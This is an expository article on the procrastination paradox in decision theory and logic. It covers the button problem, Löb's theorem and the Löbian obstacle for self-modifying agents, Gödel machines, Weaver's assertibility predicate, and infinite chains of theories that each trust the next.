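# The Procrastination Paradox and Rational Deferral to a Future Self

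## The button problem and the terms it needs

The procrastination paradox is a puzzle in decision theory and mathematical logic in which an agent wants something done, does not mind when, and reasons its way into never doing it. In the usual version, the agent wants a button pressed. At every step it can press the button or wait, and it finds what looks like a good reason to leave the pressing to its later self. The later self finds the same reason, so the button is never pressed.

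Deferral means leaving an action or a decision to a later self, and most deferral is harmless. Someone who waits for the new timetable before booking a train loses nothing and will probably book a better one. But the reasoning behind endless delay looks much like the reasoning behind sensible delay. In both cases, the person expects their later self to want the same things, think at least as well, and do what was put off. Any account of when deferral is rational has to separate the two, and the button problem is about the simplest case in which deferral clearly goes wrong.

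### The argument for waiting

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the standard statement of the button problem. An agent's only goal is for a certain button to be pressed, no matter when. At each timestep, it can either press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its source code stays the same and it faces the same situation one timestep later. There is no deadline, waiting carries no penalty, and the button never breaks.

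The agent's successor is whatever acts at the next timestep. In the button problem, the successor is the same program one step later. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that leaves itself unchanged as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent, so the same analysis covers an agent that has changed its own code or built a replacement.

By default the agent presses the button, and it waits only if it has found an argument that waiting serves the goal at least as well. In the formal version, a component called the suggester proposes an alternative to the default action, with a proof that the alternative is no worse, and the agent checks the proof before acting. This design looks cautious because the default is safe and every departure from it needs a justification.

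Now the agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I wait now.
2. At the next step I will either press or wait again.
3. If I press then, my goal is met.
4. If I wait then, my rule guarantees that I will have found an argument that a press still comes later.
5. An argument that I accept then will be a good one, so a press really does come later.
6. Either way a press comes, so I may wait now.

Fallenstein and Soares don't state the fifth line when they give the argument, but directly afterwards they say the reasoning needs what that line expresses, "a sufficient amount of trust" in the successor's reasoning. The agent at the next step is in the same position and goes through the same six lines, and so does the one after it.

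| Step | The agent's reason for waiting | Action | Presses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At step 2 I press, or I have a good argument that a press comes later | Waits | 0 |
| 2 | At step 3 I press, or I have a good argument that a press comes later | Waits | 0 |
| 3 | At step 4 I press, or I have a good argument that a press comes later | Waits | 0 |
| 4 | At step 5 I press, or I have a good argument that a press comes later | Waits | 0 |
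| 1,000,000 | At step 1,000,001 I press, or I have a good argument that a press comes later | Waits | 0 |

Each row seems fine by itself, but together they form what is known as indefinite postponement, a sequence of deferrals in which the action never happens. Because the agent is deterministic and its situation never changes, it does the same thing at every step. It therefore either presses the button at step 1 or never presses it. It can't wait for a while and then press, which is what it seems to intend.

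The argument has no starting point. Confidence at step 1 rests on confidence at step 2, which rests on confidence at step 3, and so on without end. A deadline would supply a starting point. If step 4 were the last chance to press, the agent at step 4 would press, because it could not wait and still reach its goal. The agent at step 3 could then wait, correctly expecting that the button will be pressed at step 4, and the agents at steps 2 and 1 could wait for the same reason. The inferences are the same with or without a deadline, but with one they lead to true conclusions, because the press at step 4 does not depend on anything later.

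The same gap shows up in the arithmetic. Fallenstein and Soares give pressing an expected utility of 1, and define the expected utility of waiting as the expected utility of whatever the successor does:

EU(press) = 1

EU(wait) = EU(the successor's action)

If the successor presses, waiting is worth 1. If the successor waits, the second line reads EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true whether waiting is worth 1, 0 or 0.3. The equation makes the value of waiting the same at each step in the chain but doesn't determine what that value is. The agent's argument takes it to be 1, while an observer who saw that the button was never pressed would take it to be 0.

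A person who hears the set-up sees immediately that the way to get the button pressed is to press it, even with an infinite future, so a theory of reasoning that permits waiting is missing something that people get right. The infinite set-up does contribute to the problem. No real agent has unlimited time and perfect indifference to dates, many otherwise good methods break down on infinite problems, and even a slight preference for an earlier press would make pressing at step 1 strictly the best choice. But the flaw is hard to blame on one odd design. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument does not depend on how the agent works inside, and that a system built on probabilities instead of proofs fails in nearly the same way.

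### Where the paradox comes from

The name is an analogy with a person who keeps planning to do some piece of work "later". For the paradox, Fallenstein and Soares cite a brief technical note, *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013). The note came out of a workshop held in December 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky wrote up the work and credits it mainly to Marcello Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, who had done most of it at earlier workshops. The main result, the Procrastination Theorem, concerns an infinite sequence of formal theories, each of which proves that the next one is sound.

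Yudkowsky's note is short because it is one of seven knowingly rough reports that MIRI lists from the workshop. According to Fallenstein's post *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013), earlier results had taken a long time to reach even draft form, so this time the participants wrote up their work during the workshop and in the days just after it.

The participants used the button problem to study agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent has to judge whether its rewritten version will behave well. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, classes this kind of question as robust delegation. The first agent has all the power in the sense that it decides exactly what its successor will be, but the successor has all the power in the sense that it is much more intelligent. An agent that trusts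 its successor too readily is vulnerable to the button argument, while one that trusts too little cannot approve even an obviously safe change to its own code. Löb's theorem, a result about what a theory can prove about its own proofs, makes it surprisingly hard to avoid both problems.

### Three kinds of delay

The word "procrastination" covers several kinds of delay that otherwise have little in common. In everyday use, and mostly in psychology too, a procrastinator delays despite expecting to be worse off for it. The button agent expects to lose nothing by delaying.

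The button agent delays because it does not care when the button is pressed and believes its successor will press it. People can make a similar mistake. *Language-based Games* (2013), a game theory paper, describes a smoker who believes he will quit tomorrow. Given that belief, quitting today instead would benefit his health only slightly, perhaps too little to bother with, so he smokes today. Tomorrow he believes the same about the day after. The smoker is not perfectly indifferent to timing, because each extra day does him a little harm, but like the button agent he relies on a later self to act, and that later self relies on the next one.

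An agent may also wait because acting later yields more utility. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the example of a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step and needs a fixed amount of upkeep. Suppose it holds 10 units and upkeep takes 1 unit a step. Tapping it now yields 10 units, tapping it after one step yields 19 net of upkeep, and tapping it after two steps yields 38. An agent that believes in an endless future never taps the reservoir and uses up utility on upkeep forever. Each of its comparisons can be correct, because waiting one more step and then tapping does beat tapping now, but there is no best time to stop. In the button problem, by contrast, pressing at once is the best choice, and the agent convinces itself to wait.

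A familiar kind of delay occurs when the burden of acting today feels greater than the same burden next week. A student agrees on Monday that Tuesday is the right day to start an essay, but on Tuesday prefers Wednesday. Economists call this present bias. It involves a change in preferences as the moment approaches, whereas the button agent's preferences never change. Procrastination is often attributed to such inconsistent preferences, but *Motivated Procrastination* (2024) tests another explanation, that people enjoy believing the work ahead will be easy. In a four-week experiment, participants had to complete a cumbersome task of unknown length. Conditions that left more room for wishful thinking made them more optimistic, and this optimism caused them to put off more of the work. Some human delay therefore does involve a false belief about the future, but this belief is about how hard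 the work will be, while the button agent's is about whether its successor will act.

### The logical vocabulary

The suspicious line in the button argument is the fifth, where the agent assumes that any argument its later self accepts will be a good one. Examining this assumption requires exact definitions of "argument" and "good argument", which logic provides.

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from the axioms, all explicit enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. For example, a theory of queues could have two axioms: nobody is ahead of himself, and if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, then A is ahead of C. These axioms imply that if Ann is ahead of Bob, then Bob is not ahead of Ann, because otherwise Ann would be ahead of herself.

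Peano arithmetic is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover counting, addition and multiplication, and they include induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. For example, the theory uses induction to prove that every natural number is even or odd, since 0 is even and adding 1 to an even number gives an odd number, and vice versa. The button argument resembles an induction without the step for 0.

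A theory about numbers can describe agents and buttons because numbers can encode programs and texts. For example, "This program presses the button at step 40" can be written as a statement of arithmetic.

A sentence is provable in a theory if some finite proof derives it from the axioms. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that 7 is prime by showing that no number from 2 to 6 divides it. Proofs are texts, so numbers can encode them, and the claim that a given sentence is provable can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians write □X for "X is provable".

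A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Adding the axiom 2 + 2 = 5 to Peano arithmetic makes it inconsistent, since Peano arithmetic already proves that 2 + 2 = 4. An inconsistent theory is useless as a guide to action, because every sentence follows from a contradiction.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Suppose a theory has the axiom "the agent presses the button at some step" and, for each step n, the axiom "the agent does not press the button at step n". The theory is consistent because any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and those would all be true if the agent pressed the button at a step later than any they rule out. But no history of the button makes all the axioms true, so the theory is unsound, and it is wrong in the same way as the button agent.

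A better-known example, used in Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Adding this axiom creates no contradiction, because Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. But the enlarged theory proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms, although no such number exists.

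The remaining terms classify sentences by their form. A Π1 sentence (read "pi-one") states that every number passes a test that a computer can carry out, as in "at no step does the plant explode". If such a sentence is false, checking the steps in order will eventually find the failure, but checking any finite number of steps without finding one doesn't prove the sentence true.

A Σ1 sentence ("sigma-one") states that some number passes such a test, as in "at some step the agent presses the button". A single press proves the sentence, but no finite record of waiting can disprove it, because the agent might still press the button later. The button agent's goal has this form, so the agent can never learn from observation that its reasoning has failed.

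A Σ2 sentence ("sigma-two") combines the two forms. It states that there is some number for which every number passes a test, as in "from some step onwards, the lamp stays lit". Watching the lamp for a finite time cannot settle whether this is true, because a lit lamp may later go out and a dark one may later come on for good.

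## How trust in one's own reasoning justifies endless delay

The button agent waits because it trusts whatever argument its later self will accept. Fallenstein and Soares state this trust as an axiom, which turns the case for waiting into a proof short enough to check by hand.

### An agent that acts on proofs

Their agent starts with a fallback policy, which assigns a default action to every observation it could make. The suggester reads the observation and returns either an error or an action, together with a formal proof, in some theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if a verifier finds the proof valid, and the fallback action otherwise. Fallenstein and Soares call the sentence that needs proving the target theorem:

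EU(suggested action) ≥ EU(fallback action)

The suggester can be highly capable but unreliable, because the verifier rejects faulty proofs. The fallback can be an unambitious action, such as doing nothing, which won't solve any large problem but is unlikely to destroy the world. The agent needs only a definition of expected utility in the language of set theory, not a calculated value, because the proofs work from the definition.

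A designer who believes what T proves can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. If the agent takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as the fallback. If it takes some other action, T proves that the action is at least as good.

Suppose the agent is considering a successor with the same design. To reuse the designer's argument, the agent has to carry it out inside T, so T needs a way to express "what T proves is true". The soundness schema does this with one axiom for each sentence, which states that if T proves the sentence, then the sentence is true.

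### The proof that waiting is as good as pressing

The button problem has one possible observation, and the fallback is to press. As before, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth whatever the same program achieves next. Let D be the action the program outputs, which is the same at every step.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU(wait) = EU(D) | Waiting leaves the choice to the same program |
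| 2 | D is "press", or T proves "EU(D) ≥ EU(press)" | The source code allows nothing else |
| 3 | If D is "press", then EU(D) ≥ EU(press) | The two sides are equal |
| 4 | If T proves "EU(D) ≥ EU(press)", then EU(D) ≥ EU(press) | Soundness schema for T |
| 5 | EU(D) ≥ EU(press) | Lines 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | EU(wait) ≥ EU(press) | Lines 1 and 5 |

Line 6 is the target theorem for waiting. The suggester submits these six lines with the action "wait", the verifier finds no mistake, and the agent waits. The same thing happens at the next step.

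Everything except line 4 comes from the definitions or from reading the code. (There is a small technicality. T has to prove the inequality for the particular action that D turns out to be, so Fallenstein and Soares state the schema with a variable that covers every action.)

The general proof also covers rewrites in which the successor may have a different suggester, fallback and theory T′. Its two assumptions about the world are that the agent can prove its action installs the successor, and can prove that following the successor's fallback from then on would be at least as good as following its own fallback now. The calculation allows for some probability that the successor stops working as a program that observes and then acts, perhaps because something interferes with its machinery. The remaining assumption is that T contains the soundness schema for T′. In the button problem the successor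 is the same program, so T′ is T, and T must contain its own soundness schema.

### Why a theory cannot contain its own soundness schema

Logicians can write a theory with axioms about its own proofs by using the diagonal lemma, a standard tool for producing sentences and theories that refer to themselves. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can use it to extend set theory with the soundness schema for the extended theory itself, but the resulting theory is inconsistent.

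Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the quickest way to see this. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove its own consistency. One axiom in the schema is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this axiom amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. So T proves its own consistency, and by the theorem T is inconsistent.

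This might suggest that only the axiom about 0 = 1 causes trouble, and that one could keep the rest of the schema. Löb's theorem closes off that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces it to a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about sentences that state their own provability. Martin Löb answered it three years later. Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, yet Löb showed that Peano arithmetic can prove "if B is provable, then B" only when it already proves B. The same holds for any theory T that extends Peano arithmetic:

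If T proves □B → B, then T proves B.

The proof uses three facts about provability. When T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. T also proves that provability carries over from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". And T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. Now assume that T proves □B → B, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable in T, then B". The following reasoning takes place inside T:

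1. If L is provable, then "if L is provable, then B" is provable too, because L is equivalent to it.
2. If L is provable, then "L is provable" is also provable.
3. So if L is provable, B is provable. That is, □L → □B.
4. By assumption □B → B, so □L → B.
5. But "□L → B" is equivalent to L, so this is a proof of L.
6. Since L has a proof, □L holds, and by line 4, B holds.

These steps work for any statement B, because they require only that T proves "if T proves B, then B."

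Line 4 of the waiting proof has this form, so any theory that proves line 4 already proves that D is at least as good as pressing, without using the agent's source code. The schema covers every action, so T proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which makes the fallback, in Fallenstein and Soares's words, "the worst of all possible policies". Waiting one step might have been fine in the button problem, so the flaw is clearer if the agent can also smash the button, which is worth 0. T then proves that smashing the button is at least as good as pressing it, and the verifier accepts that proof if the suggester submits it.

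The paradox involves more than this inconsistency. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that waiting is fine, but the six-line proof doesn't rely on deriving a contradiction. A careful person might accept each line, including line 4, since people who use a theory normally believe what it proves. The paradox can also arise without an inconsistent theory, because a chain of successors with different theories can procrastinate even though each theory is consistent.

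### What happens with ordinary set theory

Suppose the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally take to be consistent. ZFC lacks the soundness schema for itself, so the proof that justifies waiting fails at line 4, and the agent falls back on pressing the button.

If ZFC is consistent, even a cleverer suggester could not find another proof that waiting is as good as pressing, though Fallenstein and Soares don't take up this question. Suppose the suggester did submit a valid proof. Then the agent would wait at this step and at every later one. This can be proved in ZFC by simulating the program, which is a finite calculation, and it follows that the agent never presses and waiting is worth 0. So ZFC would prove both that waiting is worth at least 1 and that it is worth 0.

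Without the missing line, the agent also can't make changes that are plainly harmless. Suppose it could switch to a faster suggester while keeping the same verifier, theory and fallback. The designer's two-case argument shows that this change is safe, because the same verifier still checks the new suggester's proofs. But the agent can't use that argument, since it relies on the step from "ZFC proves that this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good". This is the Löbian obstacle: a consistent agent can't approve a successor by trusting the theory that the agent itself reasons in.

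Weaver gives another example in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same formal system the machine uses. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence the machine is allowed to act on. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but it can conclude only that the sentence is provable. To conclude the sentence itself, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. An agent that wants to approve a successor in this way would have to go through the successor's reasoning in advance, which leaves little point in building one that thinks faster or better.

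When the ZFC agent fails to justify waiting, it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can therefore see the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". A good solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

This is right, but it gives the ZFC agent slightly too much credit. The agent presses the button because it can't justify doing anything else and because someone chose pressing as the fallback, not because it has found a flaw in endless waiting. With a different fallback, the same inability to trust its own reasoning can keep it from pressing.

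### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester-verifier agent with an unusual fallback. If it finds no acceptable proof, it continues as a Gödel machine with the same fallback, and so on.

The design faces the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't justify rewriting itself into another machine with the same theory. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but then its reasoning would get weaker with each rewrite, which doesn't seem like self-improvement.

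The machine's inability to prove its own theory consistent creates another difficulty. To make a change, it has to prove that the change is better than carrying on as it is. But it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case it might accept a proof of anything if it carried on. Its suggester might then happen to propose the best possible policy, along with a bogus proof that the verifier would pass. So the machine can't rule out that doing nothing would lead to the best possible outcome, and therefore can't prove that any change is strictly better.

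Fallenstein and Soares don't consider a Gödel machine in the button problem, but its behavior is easy to work out. Its fallback is to stay the same and wait, so before pressing it must prove that pressing is strictly better than waiting. If it found such a proof, it would press. Its later self is the same program in the same situation, so that later self would have pressed too, and waiting would also have been worth 1. The machine could confirm this in its theory by simulating the program. The theory would then prove both that pressing is strictly better and that the two options are equal, so it would be inconsistent. A Gödel machine with a consistent theory therefore never finds the proof and never presses the button.

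This result depends on the word "strictly". If the machine only had to prove that pressing is at least as good as waiting, the proof would be trivial, because pressing is worth 1 and nothing is worth more. So the machine's caution about its own reasoning leads it to press the button only if it needs a proof in order to wait.

### Trusting proofs without calling them true

Weaver tries to give the agent a kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. One puzzle he wants to solve is very close to the button argument. Suppose a machine is allowed to act once it has proved a sentence A, and it has proved "A, or A is provable". Without the soundness schema, it can't get from this disjunction to A. Yet it seems that it should be allowed to act, because if A is provable, then surely A holds. The button agent reasons the same way about its successor, with "a press comes at some step" as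 A.

Weaver's solution uses assertible sentences, which are sentences that have a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, such a justification is a proof in the informal sense, an argument that actually establishes its conclusion, rather than a derivation in a particular formal system. We write As(A) for "A is assertible" to distinguish it from □A.

The axioms include A → As(A), which Weaver calls capture. A proof must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of A can show that A is assertible. Other axioms let "assertible" distribute over "and", "or" and "for all", and guarantee that if A → B and A are both assertible, so is B. Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, As(A) → A, which is called the release principle. He regards it as circular because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that use the release principle itself.

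Without the release principle, the liar argument doesn't reach a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture L is assertible, so L can't hold. With the release principle, it would follow that L is not assertible. But that is what L states, so L would hold after all. Weaver also has to use intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false, because that assumption would lead to a similar contradiction.

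A theory of arithmetic S, such as Peano arithmetic, can be extended to a theory S⁺ by adding the new predicate, the axioms for it, and a further axiom that all of these axioms are assertible. By Weaver's Theorem 3.1, S⁺ proves that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible. S⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. The proof is the argument most people would give for why their theory is sound. The axioms are all assertible, and each step of inference leads from assertible sentences to an assertible sentence, so the last line of any proof is assertible. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because S⁺ proves only that its consistency is assertible, not that it is consistent.

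Theorem 3.2 shows that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S⁺ doesn't prove A. It doesn't prove As(A), As(As(A)) or any longer string of this kind either, even though As(A) doesn't imply A. Weaver proves this by collecting, in stages, sentences that count as false. False sentences of arithmetic go in at the start, and As(A) goes in one stage after A. He then checks that no axiom gets into the collection, and that applying the rule of inference to sentences outside it never yields a sentence inside it.

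Given these results, he proposes that whenever a proof of A permits an action, a proof of As(A) should permit it too. This resolves the puzzle about "A, or A is provable". If A holds, As(A) follows by capture, and if A is provable in S⁺, As(A) follows by Theorem 3.1. The machine gets As(A) in either case, so it may act.

### Weaver's theory applied to the button

This looks like a problem, because it seems to make the argument for waiting to press the button valid. Weaver never discusses the button problem, so what follows is an inference from his theorems.

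Let G be the arithmetical sentence stating that the agent presses at some step. Suppose the agent reasons in S⁺, where S is sound. It waits if its suggester supplies an acceptable proof, and otherwise it presses. The outcome depends on which proofs count as acceptable.

| Proofs that the agent accepts as grounds for waiting | What S⁺ proves from the agent's source code |
|---|---|
| G | As(G) |
| G or As(G) | As(As(G)) |
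| G, As(G) or As(As(G)) | As(As(As(G))) |

The top row shows the puzzle that Weaver solved. Either the agent presses, or it has a proof of G, and in both cases G is assertible. But this agent accepts only a proof of G itself, so the argument does not justify waiting, and it presses. Relaxing the rule to accept As(G) also relaxes it for the later self, which may then wait having proved only As(G). The argument then yields only As(As(G)). It always yields one more layer than the agent accepts.

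Weaver's rule suggests an agent that accepts a proof of G with any number of layers of "assertible" in front. If this agent waited forever, G would be false. But it would have waited because it had a proof of G with some definite number of layers, and by Theorem 3.2 no such proof exists for a false sentence. So the agent eventually presses the button. It can affirm that its own reasoning is sound, in the sense of "assertible", without the button argument leading it to delay forever.

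The guarantee depends on S being sound, which can't be verified within S⁺. Weaver shows that when S is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent (the consistent but unsound theory from earlier), S⁺ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence then becomes assertible too, so an agent that acts on assertible sentences could justify waiting forever. Theorem 3.1 still holds for this theory, so S⁺ still affirms its own soundness. The protection against endless delay comes from Theorem 3.2, which the designer proves from outside S⁺.

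Handing over to a successor that acts independently also changes what an agent can prove. Weaver considers an agent that acts only if it can prove that doing so achieves a goal, and that wants to activate a second agent of the same kind. The first agent must approve in advance whatever the second might decide, and each handover adds a layer of "assertible". If the second agent requires a proof that the goal is assertible five times over, the first can prove only that it is assertible six times over.

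To let the chain continue without end, Weaver gives the agents layer counts κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1 and κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, without assigning any of them a definite value. Each agent can then approve the next. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number", and admits that the construction is nonstandard. He also offers a more conservative option, in which the successor can prove theorems but not act. The first agent can use its results as already described, and layers don't accumulate over successive handovers.

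With the button as the goal, the endless chain brings the paradox back (again by inference). Weaver's derivation permits every agent to activate the next one instead of pressing, and if they all do, the button is never pressed. Theorem 3.2 doesn't prevent this, because it covers any definite number of layers, and κ₁ must be larger than every definite number to allow infinitely many handovers. If κ₁ were 1,000, the agent a thousand handovers later would have no layers left. To wait, it would need a proof that waiting leads to a press, with no "assertible" in front, and trust in its successor could not provide one. That agent would press, so a finite κ₁ would act as a deadline.

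### Logics that keep Löb's theorem out

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model knowledge and belief. These logics have their own version of Löb's theorem if they meet four conditions:

- The agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs, such as "if I believe this sentence, then B".
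- It believes what follows from its beliefs.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it. This is called positive introspection.

Most of the standard logics meet the last three conditions, and Ahrenbach argues that any model of a human-like reasoner has to meet the first. The usual logic of belief has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. It follows that if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true, and since this conditional is a theorem, the agent believes it. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes the contradiction, which the axiom rules out. The usual logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent then knows every sentence.

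Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up positive introspection. In one of his two logics, an agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim. The other logic requires only that what the agent knows does not rule out its knowing the claim. He rejects a stronger requirement, that agents believe all their beliefs amount to knowledge, partly because it would restore positive introspection and partly because he thinks a sensible agent should be more modest.

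Ahrenbach doesn't consider successors or buttons, so applying his logics to the button is another inference. An agent that waits when it *believes* that a press will come is safe from the six-line argument. The argument would need the step from "I believe that a press will come" to "a press will come", and the logics have no such axiom for belief. For *knowledge* they do have one, and this causes a problem. Suppose that the agent waits exactly when it knows G, that a press comes at some step, and that this rule is part of its logic:

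1. If the agent knows G, then G is true.
2. If the agent knows G, it waits at every step, so G is false.
3. So the agent doesn't know G.
4. So it presses, and G is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 prove G, and the agent knows every theorem, so it knows G.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and the derivation doesn't use positive introspection. Logicians call this the knower paradox. It doesn't refute Ahrenbach's soundness proofs, because they cover his logics without self-referential sentences. But he wants the logics for agents that can reason about such sentences, and blocking Löb's theorem is not enough for these agents. Weaver keeps positive introspection, which follows from capture, and gives up the step from "assertible" to "true". That is the better choice for the button, because the argument for waiting relies on a step of that kind.

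Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Ahrenbach mentions work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. These programs can read each other's source code, and one kind cooperates if it can prove that the other will. When two copies of this kind meet, the statement "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate" is true because of how they work. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that they both cooperate, so they do.

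The programs' reasoning is as circular as the button agent's, but it is correct, because finding the proof causes the programs to do what the proof predicts. The button agent waits when it finds a proof that the button will be pressed later. If it instead pressed the button whenever it found a proof that it would do so, then by Löb's theorem such a proof would exist, and an agent that searched long enough would find it and press the button.

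## Infinite chains of theories that trust the next one

An agent can justify waiting only if its theory proves the soundness schema for its successor's theory. If both agents use the same theory, that theory proves its own soundness schema and, by Löb's theorem, is inconsistent. One solution is to give each agent a different theory. Agent 0 reasons in T(0), agent 1 in T(1), and so on forever, and each T(n) proves the soundness schema for T(n + 1) but not for itself.

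Yudkowsky says that one theory trusts another if it proves every instance of the other's soundness schema. Trust is transitive. Suppose T(0) trusts T(1), T(1) trusts T(2), and T(2) proves some sentence. Checking a proof is a calculation, so T(1) proves that T(2) proves the sentence. Because T(1) trusts T(2), it also proves the sentence. T(0) can prove that this argument works, and it trusts T(1), so it trusts T(2). The first agent in the chain can therefore approve every later agent.

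Chains of this kind are easy to build if they can end. Let U(0) be Peano arithmetic, let U(1) be Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for U(0), let U(2) add the schema for U(1), and so on. All these theories are sound. An agent that starts in U(3) can hand over to agents in U(2), U(1) and U(0), but the agent in U(0) has no weaker theory left to trust. In the button problem, that last agent presses the button, so a finite chain has the same effect as a deadline.

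Logicians have continued this construction far past the finite stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, if the original axioms are true and the stages follow a well-founded ordering, every theory in the construction is true. If the ordering isn't well-founded, the theories may be inconsistent. But a well-founded ordering has no infinite descending sequence, so an agent moving down it eventually runs out of successors. An endless chain has no bottom, so nobody can show its theories are true by starting from a true one and working up.

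### Why the simplest endless chain fails

The simplest definition makes T(n) Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for T(n + 1). Such definitions make sense, although they look circular because each theory is defined in terms of the next, without end. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof of this by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein. The diagonal lemma provides a sequence of theories that fits the definition, and any two sequences that provably fit it are equivalent, meaning that corresponding theories prove the same sentences.

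Sawin's proof of the equivalence uses Löb's theorem. Ordinary induction would work if the definition ran down a well-founded ordering, but here there is no bottom to start from. If Peano arithmetic proves the two sequences equivalent, then so does every theory in either sequence, because each includes Peano arithmetic. The extra axioms in the two sequences differ only in which sequence's provability they mention, so each theory proves the other sequence's versions of its own axioms. The sequences are therefore equivalent if their equivalence is provable, and by Löb's theorem the equivalence is then provable without that assumption.

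The simple chain is therefore inconsistent. A sequence in which every theory is inconsistent fits the definition. T(n + 1) proves 0 = 1, so the soundness schema for T(n + 1) yields 0 = 1 in T(n), making T(n) inconsistent, as the definition requires. Since all sequences that fit the definition are equivalent, none is consistent. A single theory that includes its own soundness schema, repeated at every position, also fits, so giving the theories different names makes no difference.

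### A condition that keeps the chain consistent

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a chain that avoids this problem by attaching a condition to the trust. The condition ψ(n) is "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and the chain is defined as follows:

T(n) = Peano arithmetic + "if ψ(n), then whatever T(n + 1) proves is true"

The part in quotation marks stands for a schema, with one axiom for each formula.

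Checking ψ(n) for a particular n means decoding n and seeing whether it is a valid proof of a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, no n is such a proof, and Peano arithmetic proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, one at a time. T(n) can therefore drop the condition from its axioms, which leaves the full soundness schema for T(n + 1), so each theory trusts the next.

But Peano arithmetic can't prove that ψ(n) holds for *every* n, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. This blocks the inconsistent sequence. If ψ failed at some n, T(n) would by definition be equivalent to plain Peano arithmetic. To show that the inconsistent sequence fits the definition, one would have to prove that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent if ψ fails, and Peano arithmetic doesn't prove this.

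Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, proves the consistency of a related chain by varying the argument for this one. For the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff chain, the argument begins inside ZFC:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction.
2. Peano arithmetic can check that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of T(n) add nothing to it.
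3. T(n − 1) is therefore equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic. T(n − 2) adds the schema for that theory, and so on back to T(0).
4. All these theories are sound, so T(0) is consistent.

This shows that ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent", or equivalently "if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". Now suppose T(0) is inconsistent. The proof of the contradiction can be checked in ZFC, so ZFC proves that T(0) is inconsistent, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T(0) is too.

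The consistency of the other theories follows one by one. If T(n + 1) were inconsistent, T(n) would prove this by checking the derivation of a contradiction. But T(n) also proves that T(n + 1) is consistent, since it trusts T(n + 1), so T(n) would be inconsistent too.

The proof works because a contradiction in ZFC would give the chain a bottom, and the theories above it would form a finite chain of the harmless kind. If ZFC is consistent, the chain has no bottom, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this.

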